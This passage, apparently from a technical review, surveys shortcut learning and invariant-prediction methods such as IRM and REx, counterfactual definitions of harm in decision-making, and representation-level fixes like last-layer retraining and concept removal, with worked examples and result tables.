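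### What happens when the association reverses

Veitch and colleagues tested these predictions on their Amazon reviews. They built test sets for the helpfulness task by raising the share of helpful reviews from the original 30 per cent among positive reviews and lowering it from the original 70 per cent among negative ones, while keeping half of all reviews helpful. They did the same for the clothing task, where the label causes the text.

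In both tasks, the accuracy of ordinary models fell sharply as the association moved away from its training value. In the helpfulness task, the ordinary model did worse than chance when 80 per cent of positive reviews were helpful. Reliance on sentiment can cause this, because a rule that calls positive reviews unhelpful and negative ones helpful would be right 70 per cent of the time in training but 20 per cent in that test set.

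Models trained with the penalty that matched the causal structure were more accurate on the shifted data and somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, as expected if they had stopped using the shortcut. Because the researchers created the shifts and kept the labels balanced, the experiment shows only that the theory works for shifts that satisfy its assumptions. They selected which reviews to include in the clothing task and changed the vote thresholds in the helpfulness task. Real shifts can change label frequency and the language of reviews at the same time.

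### Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization

Veitch's method needs only one training distribution, but someone has to name the shortcut and record its value for each example. Two earlier methods avoid this by using data from several environments, such as different hospitals. They assume that a shortcut's relation to the label varies between environments while the label's causal mechanism stays the same, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski explain in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020).

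Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. It treats each environment as the result of interventions that do not change the equation for the label. Given all its direct causes, the label then has the same distribution in every environment, so the method searches for sets of features with this property. This works for variables like age or income, but not for the pixels of an X-ray, because no single pixel is a meaningful cause or effect of a disease.

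Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the features instead of selecting them. One part of the model, Φ, turns the input into features, and a simple classifier, β, makes a prediction from them. Training looks for features for which the *same* classifier is the best one in every environment. If shoulder height predicts Covid strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, the best weight on shoulder height differs between the two, so Φ should leave it out. In practice, IRM minimises

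the average over environments e of R_e(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖²,

where R_e is the error in environment e. The second term is zero when no small adjustment of β would reduce the error in that environment, and λ controls how much this counts.

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed when IRM succeeds. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while d others have a relation that varies by environment. If the input is a linear function of all these features and there are more than d training environments, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the fixed features. With d environments or fewer, its optimal solution relies on the varying features. A predictor that uses only the varying features can even satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training error than the predictor IRM is supposed to find.

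For example, suppose there are two shortcuts, shoulder height and marker style, and two training hospitals. At the first hospital, the signal strength is 3 for shoulder height and 1 for marker style, with equal noise. At the second hospital the strengths are reversed. Neither shortcut has the same best weight at both hospitals, but their sum has a signal of strength 4 at each. IRM therefore treats the sum as invariant and gains accuracy by using it. A third hospital where both signals have strength 1 would expose the problem, because the sum's signal would have a strength of only 2 there. An X-ray may contain hundreds of such shortcuts, but few datasets come from hundreds of hospitals.

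If the input is a non-linear function of the features, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the varying features on almost all of the training data and uses them on almost all data from a sufficiently different environment. Its IRM penalty is very close to zero, yet its error rate can be about 97 per cent if the associations reverse strongly enough. The result does not show that training would produce such a model, but IRM's objective allows it and therefore cannot guarantee against this failure.

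Other researchers proposed modifications, such as risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results extend to REx and similar objectives. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, compared many such methods on image datasets and, as Nastl and Hardt report, found none that was systematically better than ordinary training.

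### The evidence on causal features

Nastl and Hardt avoided the difficulty of learning causal features by choosing them by hand, based on published research. For each of their 16 tasks, they identified a small set of clear causes and a wider set that added arguable ones. Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, 4 are clear causes and 17 are in the wider set. They trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. For income, they trained on other parts of the United States and tested on New England.

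In the main comparison, which covered about 42,000 trained models, models that used the wider causal set did better in new domains than models that used only the clear causes, but no better than models that used all features. Models that used only causes also lost at least as much accuracy between domains as models that used all features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common label.

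The specialised methods did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM, REx and three related methods never improved on standard models trained on the wider causal set. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions came from a task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and they all omitted the skill the question tested, which is surely a cause of a correct answer.

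One reply is that the study's causal features were not stable, so it did not test the theory. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three tasks where the causal models had lagged furthest behind. Many of the features classified as causes, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the label, while many other features had a stable one. They conclude that either the classification was wrong or the datasets lacked some common causes of the features and the label.

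Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the label depends on a causal feature x and a group of other features r, with a sign s that can change:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

The model with all features did better when s = 1 in both training and testing, but the model with only x did better when s = −1 in testing. However, the features in r help to generate y in this equation, so they are causes of y even though they are called non-causal. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of dropping features whose relation to y reverses, whether or not they are causes.

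*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) develops the point about missing common causes. Suppose that a higher dose of a drug improves recovery at every hospital, but hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses and have worse recovery rates. If the data do not record how sick patients are, a model trained on all the hospitals together may wrongly learn that the drug is harmful. Reddy and colleagues simulated data with this structure and found that IRM and REx made a similar mistake to ordinary training. Adding a feature that reflects the hidden variable helped. In the hospital example, this feature might be the share of patients who arrive by ambulance, which need not affect recovery itself.

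The 2026 version of the work, *When Shifts Happen*, compares five training methods on Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and Group DRO minimises the error on the worst-performing group in the training data. The table gives accuracy in new domains.

| Method | Clear causes | Clear and arguable causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
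| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method again did better with all features than with the clear causes alone. But three of the five did slightly better with the wider causal set than with all features, so the advantage of using all features over that set is small. The choice of method made a larger difference. With all features, IRM and REx were more than 12 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost.

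Nastl and Hardt's conclusion therefore holds for ordinary tables of personal data, where keeping only known causes is a poor way to improve accuracy in a new region or group. The replies explain this result more than they dispute it. They also show that the causal theorem is harder to apply, since a dataset seldom records every common cause. But the study does not measure worst-case risk, because a few real domains are a small sample of the interventions that the theorem covers. When a shortcut's association reverses, as in the Amazon experiment, ordinary training can fail badly. An invariance penalty does not reliably fix this, since Tan and colleagues found that it barely improved accuracy when they reversed the association in their data.

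### Using unstable features safely

If unstable features can be valuable, a model might keep them and relearn how they relate to the label in each new domain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how to do this without labelled examples from the new domain. In the paper, using a feature "safely" means using it without the loss of accuracy that normally follows when its association with the label changes.

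Their method starts with a predictor that uses only stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. In the new domain, its imperfect predictions serve as provisional labels, which show how the unstable feature now relates to the label. Suppose that half of the patients at a new hospital have Covid, and that the provisional labels are right for 75 per cent of the sick and 75 per cent of the healthy. Among images with high shoulders, 30 per cent have the provisional label "Covid". If p is the true share of Covid patients among these images, then

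0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.30,

so p is 10 per cent. High shoulders, which indicated Covid in the training data, now indicate its absence. For a patient with high shoulders whose stable features suggest a 75 per cent chance of Covid, the odds are 3 to 1 from the stable features and 1 to 9 from the shoulders. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25 per cent chance.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that with enough unlabelled data this procedure yields the best possible predictor for the new domain. They assume that the stable predictor does better than chance there, that its probabilities are accurate, and that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. The independence assumption could fail at a hospital where the sickest patients have their X-rays taken lying down, since they would have both more opacities and a different shoulder position.

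In one simulation, the stable feature was right 75 per cent of the time. The unstable feature was right 95 and 70 per cent of the time in the two training domains but only 10 per cent of the time in the test domain. Ordinary training achieved 9.9 per cent accuracy in the test domain. IRM achieved 74.9 per cent, which fits Rosenfeld's result, since there were two training domains and only one unstable feature. The new method achieved 89.2 per cent, close to the maximum of 90, because reversing a feature that is wrong nine times out of ten makes it right nine times out of ten. It also achieved 88.6 per cent in a simulation that violated the independence condition.

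The gains on more realistic data were smaller. For models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, accuracy rose from 65.4 per cent with ordinary training to 71.8 per cent. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

The guarantee also assumes that the stable features will keep predicting disease in the same way, which is a strong assumption in medicine. An opacity is less likely to indicate Covid when Covid becomes rarer, even if the disease affects the lungs as before. The method needs a batch of images from the new hospital before it can adapt. If the hospital later changes how it positions patients, the model will misinterpret shoulder position until it has enough new images to adapt again.

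## Safety as the absence of counterfactual harm

Limiting a model's worst-case risk over interventions restricts how often it is wrong, but not what happens to people when a hospital acts on its output. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm for decisions. A decision harms someone if it leaves them worse off than a default action would have, and it is safe in this sense if it harms no one. Moral philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Like safety in engineering, the definition concerns harm rather than error. But Varshney counts any sufficiently bad outcome as a harm, while this definition counts a bad outcome only if the person would have done better under the default.

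### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The reaction is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would not. The table sorts 100 patients by what would happen to them with and without each treatment.

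| | Survive either way | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

In a trial of either treatment, 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients would survive. The results could not distinguish the two treatments, because each patient is either treated or not, so nobody observes which column a patient belongs to. With these survival rates, a treatment could cause anywhere from 0 to 20 deaths per 100 patients. Doctors would still prefer treatment 1, but only because they know how the treatments work.

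### The formula

Let a be the action taken, x what we know about the person beforehand, y the outcome, and U the person's utility. If the default action is ā, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Y_ā is the outcome the person would have had under the default, and the sum runs over its possible values y*. The first factor is the probability of each outcome given what actually happened. We calculate it from a structural causal model as we would a counterfactual input, but we change the action instead of a feature. The second factor is how much better off the person would have been. Taking the maximum with zero prevents benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others.

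Suppose survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment. Half of the patients who die after treatment 2 would have survived without it, so the harm is 0.5 for a patient who dies and 0 for a survivor. Since 20 per cent die, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Expected benefit is calculated with the same formula, but with the two utilities swapped. It is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2.

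Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so maximising expected utility gives no reason to choose the harmless one. They therefore subtract λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ is the extra weight given to it. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ.

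Penalising harm can lead to different decisions from penalising risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever Alice would have earned. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, even though the trade cannot leave her worse off, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough makes the trade.

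### What objectives based on outcomes miss

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the actual outcome. Standard machine-learning objectives are all factual, including those learned from human feedback. An action is strictly harmful if another action has lower expected harm and at least as high an expected utility. Their main theorem is that for any factual objective, there is a distribution shift after which maximising the objective can lead to a strictly harmful action. Retraining after the shift does not prevent this.

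The theorem assumes that the default and at least two other actions are available, and that none of these has a worst outcome at least as good as another's best. The shift changes only how actions lead to outcomes, through the outcome's error term or its equation.

The two treatments illustrate the proof. If the designers know about the allergy, they can deduct points for deaths after treatment 2, so that the objective favours treatment 1. But in a second population, treatment 1 could save all 50 patients who would have died untreated and kill 20 of the 50 who would have survived. Its survival rate would still be 80 per cent, so the objective would still favour it, although it would kill twice as many patients as treatment 2. Deducting points for deaths after treatment 1 instead would make the objective favour the wrong treatment in the first population.

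The theorem establishes that some such shift exists, not that every shift has this effect or that a harmful one is likely. Richens and colleagues also prove that the harm-penalised objective never favours a strictly harmful action in any environment, but evaluating that objective requires the correct causal model. The two populations above would give identical trial results, so retraining on those results could not supply that model. Knowledge of the allergy would have to come from another source, such as laboratory research.

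### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to data from randomised trials, in which the improvement in a patient's symptoms at dose a is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε.

Here f is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ are random coefficients, and ε is noise. The default was a dose of zero, and utility was the improvement in symptoms.

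The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, a higher dose raises the expected harm by a much larger percentage than the average improvement. A small reduction in dose that gives up 0.2 per cent of the average improvement therefore halves the expected harm, and one that gives up 2 per cent removes 90 per cent of it.

However, the expected harm was very small to begin with. With the published parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points, so even λ = 100 lowers the dose by only 2 mg. The calculation also assumes that a patient's ε would have been the same at any dose, so it cancels out when doses are compared. No trial can check this, since nobody receives two doses at once. The experiment therefore shows how to use the formula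 but is weak evidence about how many patients the drug harms.

### Choosing the default

Suppose a patient with the disease receives no treatment and dies. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1, that treatment is the natural default, and the harm is 0.6 because treatment 1 would have saved 30 of the 50 patients who die untreated. If a passer-by with no such duty did not treat the patient, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

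Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a doctor can harm a patient while following the guidelines exactly, for example if the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If the guidelines determine the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a result of zero only means the action is no worse than itself. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare it with no drug. The reply is sound, but it means the claim "this policy does no harm" is incomplete until someone specifies the default.

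For a system that advises experts, an obvious default is the expert's own judgement. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses this default and looks for system settings that keep average harm below a chosen limit.

### The rival definition

Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility* instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

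- The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if the alternative also would not have led to something worse. For example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, and its driver needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him slightly. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed him but not strictly, because the collision would have been worse. If the car could have alerted him and he would have avoided both obstacles, the harm is strict. The definition shows that the driver and the manufacturer disagree about which actions were available, but it doesn't settle that question.

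Beckers and colleagues use a test for causation that lets us hold some facts fixed while changing the action. This matters in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before another can. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so it does not count as harm under the simple counterfactual comparison. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

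Richens and colleagues can get the same result with a version of their formula that counts only effects along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues answer with two stories that have the same causal model. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not, and no formula that uses only the causal model and the utilities can produce both judgments.

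Holding facts fixed can also lead us to count harm where there seems to be none. An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed him. If we hold fixed that this other sharpshooter did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as harm, although a rescue attempt could not have saved the soldier.

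The rival definition also considers every alternative action. Richens and colleagues point out that its quantitative version, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), counts treatment 1 as harmful because some patients who die after it (16 of the 20 in the numbers above) would have survived with treatment 2. This standard may suit an inquiry into a particular death, but it is too demanding for comparing policies in advance, when nobody knows which patients are allergic.

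### Identifying harm from data

Measuring more about patients can narrow the range of possible harm. If a test showed which patients would recover untreated, a trial of treatment 2 would show that 20 per cent of them die when treated, so the harm would be exactly 10 in 100. Such tests are seldom perfect, so the harm can usually only be narrowed to a range. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) develops bounds that use patient characteristics to narrow this range.

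The alternative is to make an assumption about how a person's outcomes under different actions are related. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this to train policies that make a series of decisions with a penalty for harm. Suppose that a treatment raises the average outcome by 1, and that outcomes with and without it are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If ρ is the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, the share of patients whom the treatment leaves worse off is

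Φ(−1/√(2 − 2ρ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 24 per cent if ρ is 0 and about 1 per cent if ρ is 0.9. The data cannot reveal ρ, so Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) explain in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that data can identify the expected value of a counterfactual utility in every population only if the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a single potential outcome. The harm formula does not have this form, because it compares two outcomes for the same person. In a choice between two actions, any utility of this form ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility. So with two actions, an aversion to harm that really depends on counterfactuals always requires assumptions that data cannot test.

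### When avoiding harm costs lives

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that giving harm extra weight can lead to absurd decisions. Someone has to play with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. If the results are independent, the chance of dying only with the seven-chamber gun is 5/42, and the chance of dying only with the six-chamber gun is 6/42. With the six-chamber gun as the default, switching has a harm-penalised value of

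6/42 − (1 + λ) · 5/42,

which is negative if λ is above 0.2. A harm-averse player would then keep the deadlier gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest first calculating the probability of surviving each gun, then applying the extra weight only to the difference between the two. They see more reason to weigh harm separately when the outcome depends on lasting facts about a person, as when two antidotes to a snakebite fail in people with different genetic conditions. Koch and colleagues reply that the roulette numbers seem reasonable in other settings. For example, a judge might prefer release to cash bail even if bail slightly reduced rearrests overall, because bail would also cause some people to be rearrested who otherwise would not have been. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice if we define them over all potential outcomes and not just the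 actual one. This answers the charge of incoherence, but the preference in the roulette case is still plainly a bad one.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different problem with a hypothetical choice between three options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment. These comparisons form a cycle because they count how many people are worse off and ignore by how much. Richens and colleagues' formula avoids the cycle as long as the default stays fixed, since each option then gets a single score.

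### Harmless shortcuts and harmful diagnoses

The harm formula depends on the action and its consequences, but not on the features that led to the action. Suppose radiologists read every X-ray at a hospital, and the hospital adds a Covid detector that can only request a second reading. If second readings carry no risk and never make a diagnosis worse, the detector harms nobody compared with the old routine, even if it relies entirely on shoulder height.

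A detector that responds only to opacities can still contribute to harm. It might correctly diagnose a patient who would have recovered untreated, and the hospital might then give a drug that causes a fatal allergic reaction. The decision to treat would leave the patient worse off than no treatment would have.

A shortcut does cause harm if a healthy patient receives the same drug because of high shoulders and dies. But if the hospital gave the drug to everyone by default, this case would not count as harm under the formula either, because the patient would have received the drug anyway.

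## Safe outputs from models that represent shortcuts internally

Safety in the epistemological sense resembles the harm formula in one respect: it depends on what a model outputs, not on how the model computes it. A prediction can therefore be safe even if quantities inside the model vary with a shortcut feature. Vandenburgh shows this with a model that receives two binary inputs, x and y, and has to report x. The other input, y, has no causal connection to x. The model computes

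z = x + 0.3xy

and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5.

| x | y | z | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | yes |

The output equals x in every row, so the model is not wrong in any alternative where it gives the same output. Its predictions are therefore safe whichever worlds we count as nearby, and they are also causally safe. The output is invariant to y, but z is not, since changing y from 0 to 1 when x is 1 raises z from 1 to 1.3. This is internal dependence, and it violates representation independence even given the label, because z determines y exactly among cases with x = 1.

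A local explanation estimates how much each input feature contributed to one result. Vandenburgh notes that such an explanation could reasonably name both x and y for the input (1, 1). One common way to divide the credit is to switch the features on one at a time, starting from zero, and average each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. This assigns 1.15 of the total 1.3 to x and 0.15 to y. The same calculation on the final output assigns all the credit to x and none to y. Vandenburgh concludes that explanations may offer only "defeasible evidence" of a problem, which further facts can override.

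One counterexample is enough to show that safe prediction does not require representation independence. The same internal dependence could still be harmful in another model that passes it on to its output.

Fawkes and Evans give an example of total internal dependence. Let Z and N be coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let X = 2Z + N. X reveals Z completely, because X is 0 or 1 when Z is 0, and 2 or 3 when Z is 1. A later variable depends only on whether X is even and on its own noise. Changing Z never changes whether X is even, so the later variable is counterfactually invariant to Z, even though a causal path runs from Z through X to it.

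This example relies on the coincidence that Z adds an even number. If Z added 3 instead of 2, changing Z would always change whether X is even. In Vandenburgh's model, by contrast, we could replace 0.3 with any number above −0.5 and all four outputs would still be right, because the cutoff discards small differences in z.

### Training for an independent representation

Some training methods nevertheless demand representation independence. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, write a classifier as f(X) = h(φ(X)), where φ turns the image into a representation and h turns the representation into a prediction. They penalise φ for differing between values of the shortcut V, whereas Veitch and colleagues penalised the output. They make three assumptions:

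- The label Y and the shortcut V both affect the image, but neither affects the other.
- Y affects the image only through a part that V leaves alone, and the image contains enough information to recover that part.
- Every combination of label and shortcut occurs in the training data.

Training minimises

Σᵢ u(yᵢ, vᵢ) · ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example, MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between the representations for V = 0 and V = 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The weights

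u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

apply to both terms and make the data resemble a population in which label and shortcut are unrelated. In one of their experiments, the model had to tell gulls from warblers, and 90 per cent of the birds appeared on the matching background. If both backgrounds are equally common, a gull over water has a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and a gull over land has a weight of 0.25/0.05, or 5. Without the weights, the penalty would discourage the model from detecting the bird, because gulls are more common over water.

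Makar and colleagues prove a guarantee of safety under distribution shift. If the discrepancy in the weighted population is at most τ and the representation determines the true label, the expected loss exceeds the loss in the weighted population by less than 2τ, no matter how the association between bird and background changes. This condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Vandenburgh's model makes no errors under any association between x and y, yet the penalty would push its coefficient of 0.3 towards zero without improving its accuracy.

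Their other experiment used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the shortcut. They selected the training data so that 90 per cent of the women had pneumonia and 90 per cent of the men did not. The table gives each model's AUROC score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Training method | Same association as in training | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
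| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty conditional on the label | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Penalty with weights | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The full method did best once the association disappeared. But if the assumptions hold, a detector that ignored sex would have scored the same in both columns, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.75 suggests that the trained model still used sex to some extent. The conditional penalty is also consistent with the causal structure, but it did worse. Makar and colleagues suspect this is because splitting each small batch of training images by label leaves too few images in each group for a stable estimate.

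The penalty also helped the model classify birds when the training data contained no association between bird and background. Makar and colleagues' explanation is that a model that is not allowed to represent the background has fewer patterns to choose from, so it needs fewer examples. This is a reason to want representations that are independent of the shortcut even where safety does not require them. However, the method works only for shortcuts that somebody has identified and recorded.

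### When an unused feature comes into use

A better argument for the demand is that models change after someone has checked them. Suppose a hospital wants fewer false alarms and raises the cutoff in Vandenburgh's model from 0.5 to 1.1. Only the input (1, 1) now produces a 1. The model misses every case with x = 1 and y = 0, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent if the four inputs are equally common. The model computes z as before, but its internal dependence on y has become output reliance. Its positive outputs are still always correct and therefore safe. Its correct negative outputs are unsafe if a case with x = 1 and y = 0 is a relevant alternative, because the model would wrongly output 0 there too.

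If the model had computed z = x, its output could not have depended on y at any cutoff. More generally, if a representation is statistically independent of a shortcut, anything later layers compute from that representation alone is also independent of the shortcut. A check of the outputs covers only the current cutoff and layers. Someone who trains a new last layer on z for a task where y is useful can recover y from z whenever x is 1.

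Some uses have no final output to check. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings, the lists of numbers that a large network computes from an image, instead of the images. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. A recipient might also infer from the embeddings that a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The embeddings' dependence on the chest tube is itself the problem here, regardless of the lung detector's output.

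### Retraining the last layer

Experiments can partly answer whether a network that represents a shortcut has to rely on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a network on images in which the background matched the bird 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 73.8 per cent on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, but reached 93.7 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds went from 38.4 to 94 per cent. Both had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data, which reached 94.7 per cent on grey.

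They therefore kept the network's representation and replaced its last layer with one trained on a small dataset containing equal numbers of every combination of label and shortcut. The other datasets in the table involve predicting hair colour, with sex as the shortcut (CelebA); contradiction between sentences, with negation as the shortcut (MultiNLI); and whether comments are toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut (CivilComments). The averages are for a population like the training data.

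| Dataset | Worst combination, before | Worst combination, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is how the last layer weights the features, not the features themselves. If so, requiring an independent representation is often unnecessary. The result also supports the worry about later changes, because the same representation served both a classifier that relied heavily on the background and one that relied on it much less.

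Replacing the last layer has limits. In a test with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, where the digit always predicted the label, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the vehicle from the representation with high accuracy. They also tried to make an image classifier rely on shape instead of texture. When the two conflicted, the original network classified by shape 21 per cent of the time. A new last layer raised this to 34 per cent, while training the whole network on images without their natural textures raised it to 81 per cent.

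In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the internal features of retrained models. They used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64 to 86 per cent, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94 to 78 per cent. The new last layer gave zero weight to 96 per cent of the network's final features, including many that responded only to patches. But it kept some mixed features, which responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Le and colleagues caution that the maps they used to identify what a feature responds to may be inaccurate.

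*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) suggests how such mixing can arise. Each image in its experiment combined an object with a digit that served as the shortcut. The network initially responded to the object and the digit in different places, but then averaged each feature over the whole image, which merged the two responses. Retraining the last layer raised the network's score from 69.9 per cent to only 81.6 per cent, where a higher score means less influence from the shortcut.

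Later work has also changed the explanation of why retraining helps. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that it worked even on data as unbalanced as the original training set. They varied the balance of both datasets and found substantial gains only when the retraining data were better balanced. A network trained from the start on data as balanced as the retraining data did about as well, so the original representation did not limit the model's performance on these benchmarks. Hill and colleagues add that retraining always depends for its success on the network having learned both the relevant features and the shortcut, an assumption that *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls "tenuous".

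### Removing a concept from a representation

Another option is to delete the shortcut from the representation. Null-space projection trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the shortcut from the representation, and then removes the direction that the probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can go wrong even under favourable conditions. When some features predict the shortcut perfectly, the probe may still use main-task features correlated with the shortcut, because they help it separate the hardest cases more clearly.

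Their illustration has one coordinate p for a person's profession and another, g, for gender, each of which we can take to be 1 or −1. A fair classifier uses only p. Suppose the probe for gender uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing that direction changes the profession coordinate from p to

0.64p − 0.48g.

Removal has made the values depend on gender, which they did not before. Two people with p = 1 but different genders now have the values 0.16 and 1.12. The classifier still gets both right with a cutoff of zero, but a cutoff of 0.5 would separate them by gender.

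Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, which a good removal method should have left unchanged. In one task, the classifier had to detect number words in a text, and the concept was sentence length. Repeated projection eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because when accuracy began to fall, changing only the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points if label and concept matched in 80 per cent of the examples. Adversarial removal, which trains the network to prevent the probe from detecting the concept, also made a classifier start using a concept it had not used before. On two Twitter datasets, it barely reduced reliance on the concept.

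These failures also weaken a common test of whether a model uses a concept, in which researchers delete the concept and check whether accuracy drops. Accuracy dropped even for classifiers that had never used the concept. Kumar and colleagues point out that a successful probe does not prove that a model relies on the concept either. Determining whether it does requires intervening on the input or on the network's internal activations.

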